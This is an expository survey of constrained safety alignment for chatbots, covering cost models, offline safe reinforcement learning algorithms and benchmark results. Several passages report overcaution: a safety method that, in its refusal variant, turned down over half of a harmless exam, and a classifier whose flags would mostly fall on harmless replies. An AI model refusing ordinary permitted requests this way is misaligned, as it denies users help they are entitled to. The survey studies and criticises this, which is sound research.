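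In an invented example, a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking. Reply A suggests putting a sedative in its food, and reply B suggests talking to the neighbour. Raters judge A more harmful than B and label A unsafe and B safe. The table shows three possible cost models.

| Cost of A | Cost of B | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the labels | Replies allowed by a limit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
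| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | B only |
| 4 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.15 | Neither |
| −2 | −4 | 0.13 | 2.15 | Both |

All three models fit the comparison equally well, but the second rules out sensible advice and the third allows the sedative. Only the labels give a reason to prefer the first. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) includes both a limit of zero and a cost loss that uses only comparisons. That loss cannot determine where zero lies, so a method that relies on it also needs information about the absolute level of harm.

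Because b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, a cost model may overestimate the harm of medical answers and underestimate the harm of insults. These errors can cancel in an average over all prompts, in which case checking only that average would miss them.

Latham and Moharrami also describe a limit that avoids the problem by requiring the new policy to improve on the reference model by a set amount, such as an average cost at least 1 lower. Adding b(x) changes both averages equally, so the difference stays the same. A developer who has only comparisons could use such a limit, but could then claim only that the new chatbot is safer than the old one, which may not be enough if the old one was dangerous.

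*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that comparisons can distort a reply's cost even when labels are present. Five replies to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. If all five replies are harmless, the least harmless one still loses all four of its comparisons, and each loss raises its cost, perhaps above zero.

The pressure is real, but the counting argument seems too strong. The loss in *Safe RLHF* includes a label term for each reply in every comparison, so ten comparisons add twenty label terms. The ranking and label requirements are also compatible, since costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 satisfy both. Whether a safe reply's cost ends up above zero probably depends on how a developer weights the terms and how well the network can fit them.

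### Learning the boundary inside the model

A developer can also learn the limit itself from examples. Each layer of a language model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers. Chen and colleagues look for boundaries that separate the lists for safe text from the lists for unsafe text. Their method, called the Safety Polytope after the many-sided shape the boundaries enclose, needs only safe and unsafe labels.

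The method takes the list of numbers computed at the end of each labelled text and passes it through a small extra network to produce features f. It then learns several boundaries, each of the form φ·f ≤ ξ. The weights φ determine which features count towards that boundary, and ξ is its threshold. Text is inside the safe region only if it satisfies every inequality. Training penalises a safe example for coming too close to any boundary, and an unsafe example for failing to cross the boundary assigned to it.

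Once the boundaries are in place, the program checks the representation before the language model produces each word. If the representation is outside the safe region, the program looks for a nearby one inside it and continues from there, without changing the language model's weights. As a simplified example, suppose there are two features, with limits of 0.5 for violence and 0.3 for sexual content. A representation at (0.8, 0.1) exceeds the violence limit, so the program moves it to (0.5, 0.1).

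Chen and colleagues tested the method against nine kinds of adversarial prompt designed to extract harmful replies. For each model, they trained the method on examples of the three most effective kinds. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.92 to 0.26 per cent for Llama2-7B, from 55.77 to 3.25 per cent for Ministral-8B, and from 27.57 to 11.81 per cent for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects hardly changed.

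The boundaries also responded to recognisable topics, although Chen and colleagues had not supplied any categories. For instance, one responded mainly to kidnapping and another mainly to sexual content.

Two results for Ministral-8B are reasons for caution. Under many attacks, the method made the model's output incoherent, and an incoherent reply can count as a successful defence even though it helps no one. Chen and colleagues also tried refusing every request that fell outside the safe region, instead of adjusting the representation, and Ministral's exam score dropped from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent. If the model refused the same share of questions it could answer as of those it could not, it refused more than half of the exam. The learned region evidently excluded many harmless questions, but this error was hidden when the method only adjusted the representation.

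Such a boundary also differs from a cost limit because it applies at every word, so a safe reply cannot offset a harmful one. But the thresholds come from the labels, and a developer cannot simply set them to allow, say, five harmful turns per hundred conversations.

### What the data must contain

A cost model cannot learn where harm begins from a log with all harmful replies removed. If every label is "safe", the network can fit the labels almost perfectly by giving every reply a cost of −10. It could still learn from the comparisons that some harmless replies are better than others, but it would not learn to give any reply a positive cost. The chatbot would then appear to stay within the limit whatever it wrote.

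A partial exception is a 2024 result by Lindner and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues draw on. It shows how to infer a cautious limit from safe behaviour alone. If several policies are known to respect the limits, any behaviour that matches a mixture of them on the relevant features respects the limits too. A developer could in principle apply this to a cleaned log, but it would rule out safe behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. The developer would also need to know that the recorded policies were safe, which filtering out swear words does not establish.

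A log with only a few harmful replies is better than one with none, but it still gives poor estimates. *Safe RLHF* shows how quickly harmful replies can become scarce. Raters judged 53.08 per cent of the starting model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45 per cent of the final model's. At those rates, 1,000 replies would include about 531 harmful ones from the starting model but only about 25 from the final model, an average of fewer than two for each of the 14 harm categories. From the second round on, the researchers therefore wrote new prompts to provoke harmful replies. They had chosen Alpaca-7B as the starting model partly because it produced both harmless and harmful replies to the same prompt, which made comparisons between replies more informative.

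Latham and Moharrami state a related condition mathematically. The replies in the comparisons have to differ in every feature that affects the score. If both replies in every pair are polite, even a million pairs can't be used to estimate how rudeness affects the score. If only a few pairs differ in politeness, the effect can be estimated, but the guarantees that depend on the estimate are weak.

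Too many harmful examples cause a different problem. In the larger BeaverTails release, 55 per cent of the labels are "unsafe", far more than one would expect in ordinary use. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues trained a safety classifier that caught 94 per cent of unsafe pairs and wrongly flagged 7.65 per cent of safe ones. Suppose the same error rates held for 10,000 ordinary replies, of which 100 were harmful. The classifier would catch 94 harmful replies and flag 757 harmless ones, so about eight out of nine flags would be wrong. Training a chatbot to avoid these flags would mostly teach it to avoid harmless replies.

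The data should also resemble the replies of the chatbot that the developer wants to limit. The replies in the first BeaverTails release averaged 61 words and came from a model that was weak even by the standards of 2023. Researchers still use this kind of data. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports experiments with Alpaca-7B on a 10,000-sample version of PKU-SafeRLHF. Reusing such data makes results easier to compare across papers, but a cost model trained on short answers to blunt questions may misjudge a long, tactful reply that encourages a bad decision. Both datasets consist of single questions and answers, so a label for mental manipulation can cover only what is visible in one exchange.

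### How reliable the labels and costs are

In the larger BeaverTails release, raters agreed on 81.68 per cent of safe or unsafe labels but only 60.91 per cent of harmlessness rankings. If raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each gives the correct label about 90 per cent of the time and the correct ranking about 73 per cent. A perfect cost model would then match a single rater's rankings only about 73 per cent of the time. The cost model that Ji and colleagues trained on the first release reached 74.37 per cent, so disagreement among raters may explain most of its apparent errors. Test accuracy on such rankings is therefore a poor way to identify a better cost model.

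Labelling mistakes also change the size of the costs. Suppose 98 per cent of careful raters would call a reply unsafe. With enough data, the label term on its own would give that reply a cost of 3.9. If one label in ten is flipped, only 88 per cent of the recorded labels are "unsafe", and the cost falls to 2.0. The cost is still positive, which correctly marks the reply as unsafe, but an average cost now understates how clearly harmful the reply is.

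Raters disagree partly because people differ about what is harmful. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the BeaverTails raters had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of views in the data. AI assistance, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, can make labels more consistent, but if raters tend to accept the AI's suggestions, they will also repeat its errors.

The cost models in *Safe RLHF* put 95.62 per cent of replies on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only 84.54 per cent in the second and 85.88 per cent in the third. The drop coincided with the new, deliberately provocative prompts, which were probably harder to judge. This suggests that a cost model's accuracy on one set of prompts is a poor predictor of its accuracy on more difficult ones.

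*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports much larger errors. Experts judged a *Safe RLHF* chatbot's replies to 1,000 prompts and confirmed at least 714 as safe. The *Safe RLHF* cost model marked only 94 replies as safe, and the experts confirmed 86 of those, so it correctly marked at most 12 per cent of the safe replies. It gave an unsafe score to a harmless reply that advised a user to call a locksmith, apparently because the reply mentioned picking a lock. The paper's own cost model, trained on 2,500 pairs with safe or unsafe labels and no comparisons, correctly marked all 714.

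That last figure favors the new model, because the 714 replies include only safe ones that it found, and the experts may have judged others safe too. The researchers also tested the old model, a rival to theirs, on prompts from their own dataset and under their own definition of harm. Even so, the old model's failure is too large to dismiss. The few replies it called safe usually were, but it called almost all the others unsafe, as one would expect from a cost model whose zero is in the wrong place.

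PKU-SafeRLHF provides evidence to the contrary. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade replies on a four-point scale, where only the top grade counted as safe, and compared the grades with their cost model's scores. A cost of zero fell between the top two grades, matching the boundary between safe and unsafe. But this result is an average over many replies, so the model could still make large errors on particular topics.

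The BeaverTails experiment favours comparisons over a set of category classifiers, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* favours a single classifier trained on carefully chosen examples. The two studies used different cost models, prompts and raters, so their results do not directly contradict each other or settle whether comparisons do more good than harm. Separating the effect of the labels from the effect of the data would require training both kinds of cost model on the same replies and having independent raters check them.

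## Offline algorithms that obey a cost limit

Once every recorded step has a cost, an algorithm must use only those records to find a policy that earns a high reward within the cost limit. Researchers developed the main algorithms on simulated robots and vehicles, where the cost might be the force on a motor or the number of collisions. These algorithms differ mainly in how they guard against cost estimates that are too low.

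### Why errors in cost do more damage

An algorithm uses reward estimates to rank actions, so an error that is the same for every action does no harm. If a critic rates every reply 0.1 too high, the best reply still comes first. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) points out that cost estimates have to be right in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit. If a critic underestimates every cost by 0.1, a limit of 0.2 allows replies with a true cost of up to 0.3. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds that overestimating costs makes the policy needlessly cautious.

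Random errors are dangerous too, because the policy can choose a reply whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose several candidate replies all have a true cost of 0.3, and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each reply then has a 16 per cent chance of receiving an estimate below a limit of 0.2. The chance that at least one reply does so is 58 per cent with five candidates and nearly 100 per cent with 50. If the harmful replies also have the highest predicted rewards, the policy will pick one of those estimated to be under the limit.

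A developer can reduce this risk by training several cost critics and comparing their estimates. In the earlier example of the user who cannot sleep, no agent in the log advised doubling a dose of sleeping pills. Suppose three critics estimate the cost of that advice at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, and the limit is 0.2. The advice would be allowed if the developer used the mean estimate, 0.15, but not if they used the maximum, 0.40. The maximum is the better guide here because such wide disagreement suggests that the critics had little relevant training data.

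The usual safeguard for reward is to take the lowest estimate. For cost, this would give 0.02. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) apply the safeguard to reward but not to cost.

Taking the maximum of the critics' cost estimates makes the chatbot less useful. If each of three critics independently puts a harmless reply over the limit 10 per cent of the time, the maximum excludes 27 per cent of harmless replies. The maximum also gives no protection when all three critics make the same mistake, which is quite likely if they were trained on the same log.

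### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

A simple approach would be to keep the expected cost below the limit while keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that these two requirements can conflict. If half the log comes from careless agents, a policy that resembles the log will be careless about half the time. Deleting the careless half removes the conflict, but also some of the most rewarding actions, which might have been safe when combined with different actions.

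Their algorithm, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), drops the second requirement and instead assigns a high cost to actions outside the data. In the notation used earlier, with d as the limit, it repeats three updates:

1. The cost critic Q_c minimises E[(Q_c(s, a) − c − γQ_c(s′, a′))²] − αE[Q_c(s, ã)]. The first term fits the recorded costs, with s′ as the next state and a′ as the policy's action there. The second term raises the cost of an unfamiliar action ã. The weight α stops growing once these costs exceed 1.5 times the limit.
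2. The reward critic Q_r learns to match r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d] · Q_r(s′, a′). The factor 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so future rewards count only if the critic considers the next action safe.
3. The policy maximises the average of 1[Q_c(s, a) ≤ d] · Q_r(s, a).

To find unfamiliar actions, CPQ first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses recorded actions and reconstructs them. CPQ treats an action as unfamiliar if its compressed form is unusual.

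In the sleeping-pill example, the first update would raise the estimated cost of the dangerous advice to about 0.3. The advice's false reward of 0.9 would then count as zero. The second update would also lower the value of the previous turn from 0.72 back to 0.48, the value that the recorded replies support.

Counting an unsafe action as zero works only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. CHAI, the haggling bot described earlier, loses 20 points when a negotiation ends in rejection. If every safe reply led to rejection, an unsafe reply counted as zero would look best. A developer would have to shift such rewards above zero before using CPQ.

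Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with the force on the motors as the cost. Each dataset contained two million steps, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than two standard offline methods modified with a Lagrange multiplier. Its cost was sometimes below the limit because the autoencoder had misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

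Their proofs give limited guarantees. One shows that a suitable α lifts the estimated cost of rare actions above the limit, but it requires every such action to have some probability in the data, so it does not cover advice that nobody ever gave. Another shows that the final policy's estimated cost stays within the limit, but it does not bound how far the true cost might exceed the estimate.

### Reweighting the recorded behaviour

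COptiDICE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, avoids separate critics for reward and cost. It calculates how much more or less often a good policy would produce each recorded combination of state and action. The weight w(s, a) is the combination's share under the new policy divided by its share in the data. The problem then becomes:

maximise over w: E[w(s, a) r(s, a)] − αD(w)

subject to: E[w(s, a) c(s, a)] ≤ d

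Both averages use the recorded data, and D(w) penalises weights far from 1. Another condition ensures that some policy could produce the reweighted data, since a policy can reach a state more often only by taking the actions that lead there more often.

In an invented log with a single decision, the agent gave a cautious reply 60 per cent of the time, with reward 0.6 and cost 0.1, and a bold reply 40 per cent of the time, with reward 0.9 and cost 0.4. The average cost is 0.22, which exceeds a limit of 0.2. Without the penalty D(w), the best policy within the limit gives the bold reply a third of the time, so the weight of the bold reply is 0.33/0.40, or 0.83, and the weight of the cautious reply is 1.11. The average cost is then exactly 0.2 and the average reward is 0.7.

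For longer tasks, the algorithm calculates a score e for each recorded step:

e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γν(s′) − ν(s)

Here ν(s) acts as an estimate of how well the policy can do from state s. The value of e is high when an action does better than expected after its cost is subtracted. Steps with high e receive a large weight, and steps with low e receive little or none. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

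This version often broke its limit in practice, because a finite dataset gives an imperfect estimate of the cost. Lee and colleagues replaced the estimate with an upper bound. A second optimisation reweights the records to make the estimated cost as high as possible, while staying within a KL divergence of ε from the real data. The policy must keep this higher estimate within the limit. In the invented example, if the bound were 20 per cent above the original estimate, the policy could give the bold reply only 22 per cent of the time.

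To test this, Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 random decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1. The policy that supplied the data had a cost of 0.09 in one set of tests and 0.11 in another. When that cost was 0.11, only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit, though it earned somewhat less reward when the dataset was small. The methods that only stayed close to the data violated the limit badly, and a KL penalty that keeps a chatbot close to a harmful reference model can lead to the same problem.

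### Requesting a low cost

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues treats a recorded episode as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. It learns to predict each action from the recent steps, along with the total reward R and total cost C from that step to the end of the episode. According to the summary in *CORMA* (2026), training minimises the average of −log π(a | recent steps, R, C), with an extra term that keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic.

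After training, the developer sets a high reward target and a cost target equal to the permitted cost. After every step, the program subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred from their respective targets. If a chatbot starts with a cost target of 0.2 and its first reply has a cost of 0.05, the target for the rest of the conversation is 0.15. Because the cost target is set after training, a developer can tighten the limit without retraining, which neither CPQ nor COptiDICE allows.

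A Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) may not meet the cost target it is given. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared the target and actual costs of trained CDT policies. Depending on the task, the actual costs exceeded the targets, fell far below them, or did both at different targets.

Chance can mislead this method even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose that in 100 recorded conversations the agent gave risky advice. In 90 of them the user ignored the advice, came to no harm and rated the conversation 0.9, but in the other ten the user was harmed. In another 100 conversations the agent gave safe advice, and every user was unharmed and gave a rating of 0.6. If the developer requests a reward of 0.9 and a cost of zero, the only conversations that match contain risky advice, so the policy will give risky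 advice every time and harm one user in ten.

The theoretical analysis in the 2025 paper excludes most such cases by assuming that the same action in the same state almost always has the same result. It also assumes that the data contain episodes close to the requested totals. Under these and some technical assumptions, the gap between requested and actual totals consists of a small bias and a random error. The random error grows with the square of the episode's length H and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes n. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the random error, as would losing 15 out of every 16 recorded episodes. The paper's remedy is to try out targets cautiously in the real environment, which for a chatbot would mean on live users, and predict from the results which other targets are safe.

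CDT's developers also proposed judging a dataset's difficulty by comparing the best reward among recorded episodes within the cost limit with the best reward among those at or above it. If the best safe conversation scored 7 and the best harmful one 5, an ordinary offline algorithm might stay safe just by seeking reward. Liu and colleagues found that this often happens in such datasets. If the best harmful conversation scored 10, the same algorithm would tend towards harm. Chatbot logs are difficult in this sense when users give their highest ratings to flattery or dangerous instructions.

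### Avoiding situations that lead to violations

CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT all allow a certain amount of cost. FISOR, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), aims for no violations at all. It has to account for future violations, because a state can be safe now and still make one unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at high speed a few metres from a wall has not crashed, but it cannot brake in time. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible.

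The method learns a value Q_h, which tracks the worst violation ahead instead of adding up costs:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

V_h(s′) = the lowest Q_h(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Suppose h(s) is −1 in a safe state and +1 in an unsafe one. With γ = 0.9, a car one step from an unavoidable crash has a value of −0.1 + 0.9, or 0.8. Two steps away, the value is 0.62. A positive value marks a state as infeasible, so the policy should avoid reaching it. But seven steps before the crash, the value is −0.04, so the state is wrongly marked as feasible. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive up to 68 steps before the crash.

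Choosing the lowest predicted danger over all possible actions would favour actions whose danger the critic underestimates. FISOR therefore estimates this minimum from the recorded actions alone, using an asymmetric loss like the one in implicit Q-learning. It learns reward values by implicit Q-learning too. The policy then imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to rewarding actions in states where it can stay safe and to the least dangerous actions in states where it cannot. Training needs no Lagrange multiplier to balance reward and safety.

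### How often the methods stay within their limits

The team that developed CDT also built DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the benchmark that most later work uses. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes its 38 simulated tasks and more than 75,000 recorded episodes. In 29 tasks, robots move around, run, or follow a circle without leaving a safe area. The other nine involve driving. To collect the data, the team trained policies under many different cost limits, so the episodes show behavior ranging from cautious to reckless. They then removed some of the episodes that had similar rewards and costs.

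Filters can make the datasets harder to learn from. One removes the best safe episodes. Another relabels some high-cost episodes as low-cost and raises their rewards, which simulates a log with misleading labels.

The benchmark reports normalised cost, which is the policy's actual cost divided by its limit. A value of 1 means the cost equals the limit, and 2 means it is twice the limit. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual protocol, in which researchers test each method under three limits and with three random starts. The limits are 10, 20 and 40 for some tasks and 20, 40 and 80 for others.

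*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter comparison on eight of the tasks, with a cost limit of 5. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit, and its average cost and reward over all eight.

| Method | How it limits cost | Tasks within the limit | Normalised cost | Normalised reward |
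|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | Adjusts a weight on cost during training | 8 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | Avoids infeasible states | 6 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | Switches between several trained policies | 6 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| CPQ | Assigns a high cost to unfamiliar actions | 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| CCAC | Gives the limit to the policy and critics as an input | 4 | 6.59 | 0.59 |
| CDT | Requests a target cost | 2 | 2.07 | 0.61 |
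| COptiDICE | Reweights the data under a bound on cost | 1 | 8.80 | 0.55 |
| BC-Safe | Imitates only the safe episodes | 1 | 2.03 | 0.46 |

CPQ and CAPS have average costs below 1, but CPQ exceeded the limit on three tasks and CAPS on two. An average over prompts can hide a harmful reply in the same way. CDT earned the highest average reward but broke most of its limits, so comparing the algorithms by reward alone would be misleading.

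BC-Safe is relevant to attempts to make a chatbot safe by filtering its log. It learned only from episodes that obeyed the cost limit, yet it exceeded the limit on seven tasks, usually by less than two thirds of the limit. Small errors can lead an imitator into situations that were absent from its training episodes.

O3SRL is the method of Chemingui and colleagues themselves. Its name refers to online optimisation, but it collects no new data. The term means that the algorithm keeps adjusting the weight λ as training proceeds. The main experiments used five possible weights between 0 and 5, and training repeats the following steps:

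1. The algorithm picks a weight λ at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. It replaces each recorded reward with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d), so a step loses reward if its cost exceeds an even share of the limit.
3. An ordinary offline algorithm makes ten small updates to the policy with these new rewards.
4. The algorithm makes the weight less likely if the policy's estimated total is high, and more likely if it is low.

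When a policy exceeds the cost limit, large weights produce low totals, so the last step makes large weights more common, which pushes the cost down. When a policy is under the limit, small weights become more common and allow more reward. The method doesn't need a separate estimate of each new policy's cost, which is often unstable to compute. It still depends on estimated totals, so errors in the critic can distort its results.

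Chemingui and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm comes close to the best possible balance, with an error that shrinks as the data and training rounds increase. The proof applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but the practical version keeps only the last policy to save memory.

The score of eight out of eight needs qualification. On one task, where a drone must fly fast within set bounds, the normalised cost over three training runs averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, these figures imply that two runs had almost no cost and one reached about twice its limit. A developer who trains only one policy could therefore get one that exceeds the limit. Chemingui and colleagues also chose a tight limit to show the strengths of their method, although the method stayed within looser limits of 20 and 40 on the four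 tasks where they tried them.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine CDT-style prediction with critics for reward and cost. They claim that their method outperforms strong competing methods across all 38 DSRL tasks and that the policy adapts to new cost limits without retraining. Their theoretical analysis, like the 2025 analysis of CDT, covers environments where the outcomes of actions are nearly certain.

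### Learning from data with few violations

DSRL contains plenty of unsafe episodes, but a company's log may contain very few. Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 robot tasks and trained several algorithms on the rest. FISOR exceeded the cost limit on all 17. Without violations to learn from, it could not learn which safe states were about to become unsafe, so its policies entered unsafe states while maximizing reward.

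PROCO replaces the missing unsafe examples with a written description of what is unsafe. A language model turns the description into a cost function, a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The language model is told to write a cautious version that also flags states close to the boundary. PROCO then tests the program on up to 100 real unsafe examples and on the safe data. The program must flag every unsafe example and should flag only a limited share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.

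PROCO also trains a network on the safe data to predict the result of each action. It simulates a few steps ahead from recorded states, with some random variation, and keeps the episodes that end in a violation. FISOR or a similar algorithm can then learn from these episodes which states to avoid.

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit, safe data only | With PROCO | Reward, safe data only | With PROCO |
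|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The gain in safety and the loss of reward are both large. (LSPC is the method from the 2024 latent-policy paper.) Although these algorithms aimed for zero violations, the test counted a policy as safe if its total cost per episode was 10 or less. PROCO also worked less well when the simulation ran further ahead in the navigation tasks, where the consequences of an action are harder to predict. When all the original unsafe data were available, PROCO still improved safety but reduced reward.

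This evidence supports the earlier argument that a log without harmful replies cannot show where harm begins. It also suggests that a written rule and a few real violations can supply much of the missing information, at least when a short program can express the rule. "Do not encourage dependence" is much harder to program than an easy rule like "Do not cross this line."

### A hypothetical cost critic for a chatbot

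The experiments with these algorithms used simulated robots, simulated vehicles and randomly generated decision problems. They included no conversations, so they give no direct evidence of how often a chatbot trained this way would exceed its limit. The design below combines published parts, and its performance is unknown.

A natural starting point is a system that chooses one reply from a short list at each turn, such as the mixture-of-experts dialogue manager of Gupta and colleagues. A developer could add a cost limit as follows:

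1. A cost model scores every recorded agent reply for harm, with the earlier conversation and the user's next message as context.
2. Several cost critics learn to predict the total cost from each reply to the end of the conversation. For every recorded turn, the target is its cost plus γ times the predicted cost of the reply that the new manager would choose next.
3. Following CPQ, training raises the cost of candidate replies that are unlike anything in the log.
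4. The reward critic counts a future reply only if its highest cost estimate is within the limit, so an earlier turn earns no credit for leading to a forbidden reply.
5. During a conversation, the program discards every candidate whose highest cost estimate exceeds the limit. The manager chooses among the rest by expected reward, and sends a safe reserve reply if nothing is left.

Using the recorded agent's next reply in the second step would be easier, since no critic would have to evaluate unfamiliar text, but the critics would then learn how much harm follows when a human agent continues the conversation. A bad reply may appear to cause little harm in the log because an experienced agent repaired the damage a turn later, which the chatbot might not do.

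An algorithm must also define how the limit applies partway through a conversation. At every step, CPQ compares the expected future cost with the whole limit, regardless of the cost already incurred, while CDT first subtracts that cost from the limit. If the limit is 0.2 and a chatbot has already caused a cost of 0.15, CPQ allows up to 0.2 more and CDT allows only 0.05.

### What does not carry over to conversation

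The hopping robot in the CPQ experiments has three motors, so an action is three numbers, and a network can learn which combinations are common. A dialogue manager with a short list of replies still has to check whether each one resembles those in the log. A detector that measures general resemblance may accept both "Take one tablet" and "Take ten tablets" because the wording is so similar, even if the log contains only the first. COptiDICE has a related problem. Almost every pair of conversation and reply occurs only once in a log, so its weights would depend heavily on which conversations the network treats as similar.

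People are also less predictable than simulated motors. The practical training objective of COptiDICE is exact only when each action has just one possible result, and the analyses of CDT and related methods make similar assumptions. A log records how a user reacted to one reply but gives no direct information about how she would have reacted to a different one. It may also record a cost of zero for bad advice that she followed after closing the chat.

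FISOR's aim of zero violations is particularly hard to apply to chatbots. If any harm to the user counts as a violation, almost every conversation is infeasible, because there is always some chance that a person will react badly to a sensible reply. If only harmful statements by the chatbot count, almost every conversation is feasible, because the chatbot can always refuse to answer. Under either definition, separating feasible from infeasible conversations does little to help choose between useful replies. A developer could set the boundary at a certain probability of harm, but that would mean returning to a limit that accepts some violations.

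Simulators calculate costs exactly, whereas a chatbot's costs come from a cost model trained on the judgements of people who often disagree. The benchmark results therefore leave out one of the main sources of error in dialogue. DSRL's filter for misleading labels comes closest to reproducing this error, but it changes labels by a fixed rule, while raters' mistakes tend to vary with a reply's subject and tone. These errors would also affect CDT after training, since it needs the cost of each reply to update its target. If a cost model assigns 0.01 to replies with a true cost of 0.10, ten such replies use only half of a limit of 0.2, although their true total is five times that limit.

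Chatbots are also harder to test than simulated robots. Researchers can run a finished robot policy in the simulator for 20 episodes and measure its true cost without hurting anyone. A chatbot developer can use simulated users, as Gupta and colleagues did, but these users may not react like distressed people. The developer can also hold back part of the log for a safety test before release, as Seldonian methods do, but those records contain the old agents' replies, so the developer has to estimate the new chatbot's cost from conversations it never had.

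## Balancing helpfulness against harm with a Lagrange multiplier

The algorithms tested on robots add up cost over many steps. Most researchers who limit harm in language models consider one prompt and one reply, and this simpler problem has an exact solution on paper. Let r be the reward, c the cost, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The problem is:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

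subject to: E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0

The averages cover all prompts x and the policy's replies y. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The limit is often zero because a typical cost model gives unsafe replies positive costs and safe replies negative ones.

### The exact solution

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price on harm:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λc(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

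With λ = 2, a reply that causes one more unit of cost must earn two more units of reward to score equally well. For any fixed λ, the best policy is:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add to 1. This policy maximizes L because, for a single prompt, L equals β ln Z_λ(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_λ, which is zero when π = π_λ and positive otherwise.

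λ is too low if the average cost of π_λ is above zero, and can be lowered as far as zero to allow more reward if the average cost is below zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average cost never rises as λ increases. The cost falls fastest when the policy's replies to the same prompt differ widely in cost. If every possible reply to a prompt is equally harmful, changing λ can't reduce the cost for that prompt.

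Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that at the right λ, the best policy for L is also the best policy within the limit, as long as some policy can keep its average cost strictly below the limit. In the earlier example of three chatbots, no fixed weight led to the right choice because the developer had to pick one of three finished products. A language model, by contrast, can shift probability between replies by any amount, and the KL term gives each weight a single best mixture of replies. In theory, then, λ has to change during training only because nobody knows its right value in advance.

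The formula doesn't remove the need for training, because nobody can compute Z_λ(x), which is a sum over every possible string of words. Latham and Moharrami use the same formula to learn from fixed pairs of replies, and they acknowledge that exact calculation is a substantial assumption for unrestricted text.

### An example with three replies

Suppose a user asks a risky question, β is 1, and the model has only three possible replies. The reference model refuses with probability 0.2, gives a careful answer with probability 0.3 and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.5. In the same order, the replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and costs of −1, −0.5 and 2. The table applies the formula for several values of λ.

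| λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.44 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| 1.6 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.05 | −0.54 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.82 | 0.36 |

At λ = 0, training optimizes only reward, and the policy gives the harmful answer more often than the reference model does. At a λ of about 0.93, the average cost reaches zero, which satisfies the constraint. Yet about a quarter of the policy's replies are still harmful, because the negative costs of refusals and careful answers offset the positive costs of harmful ones.

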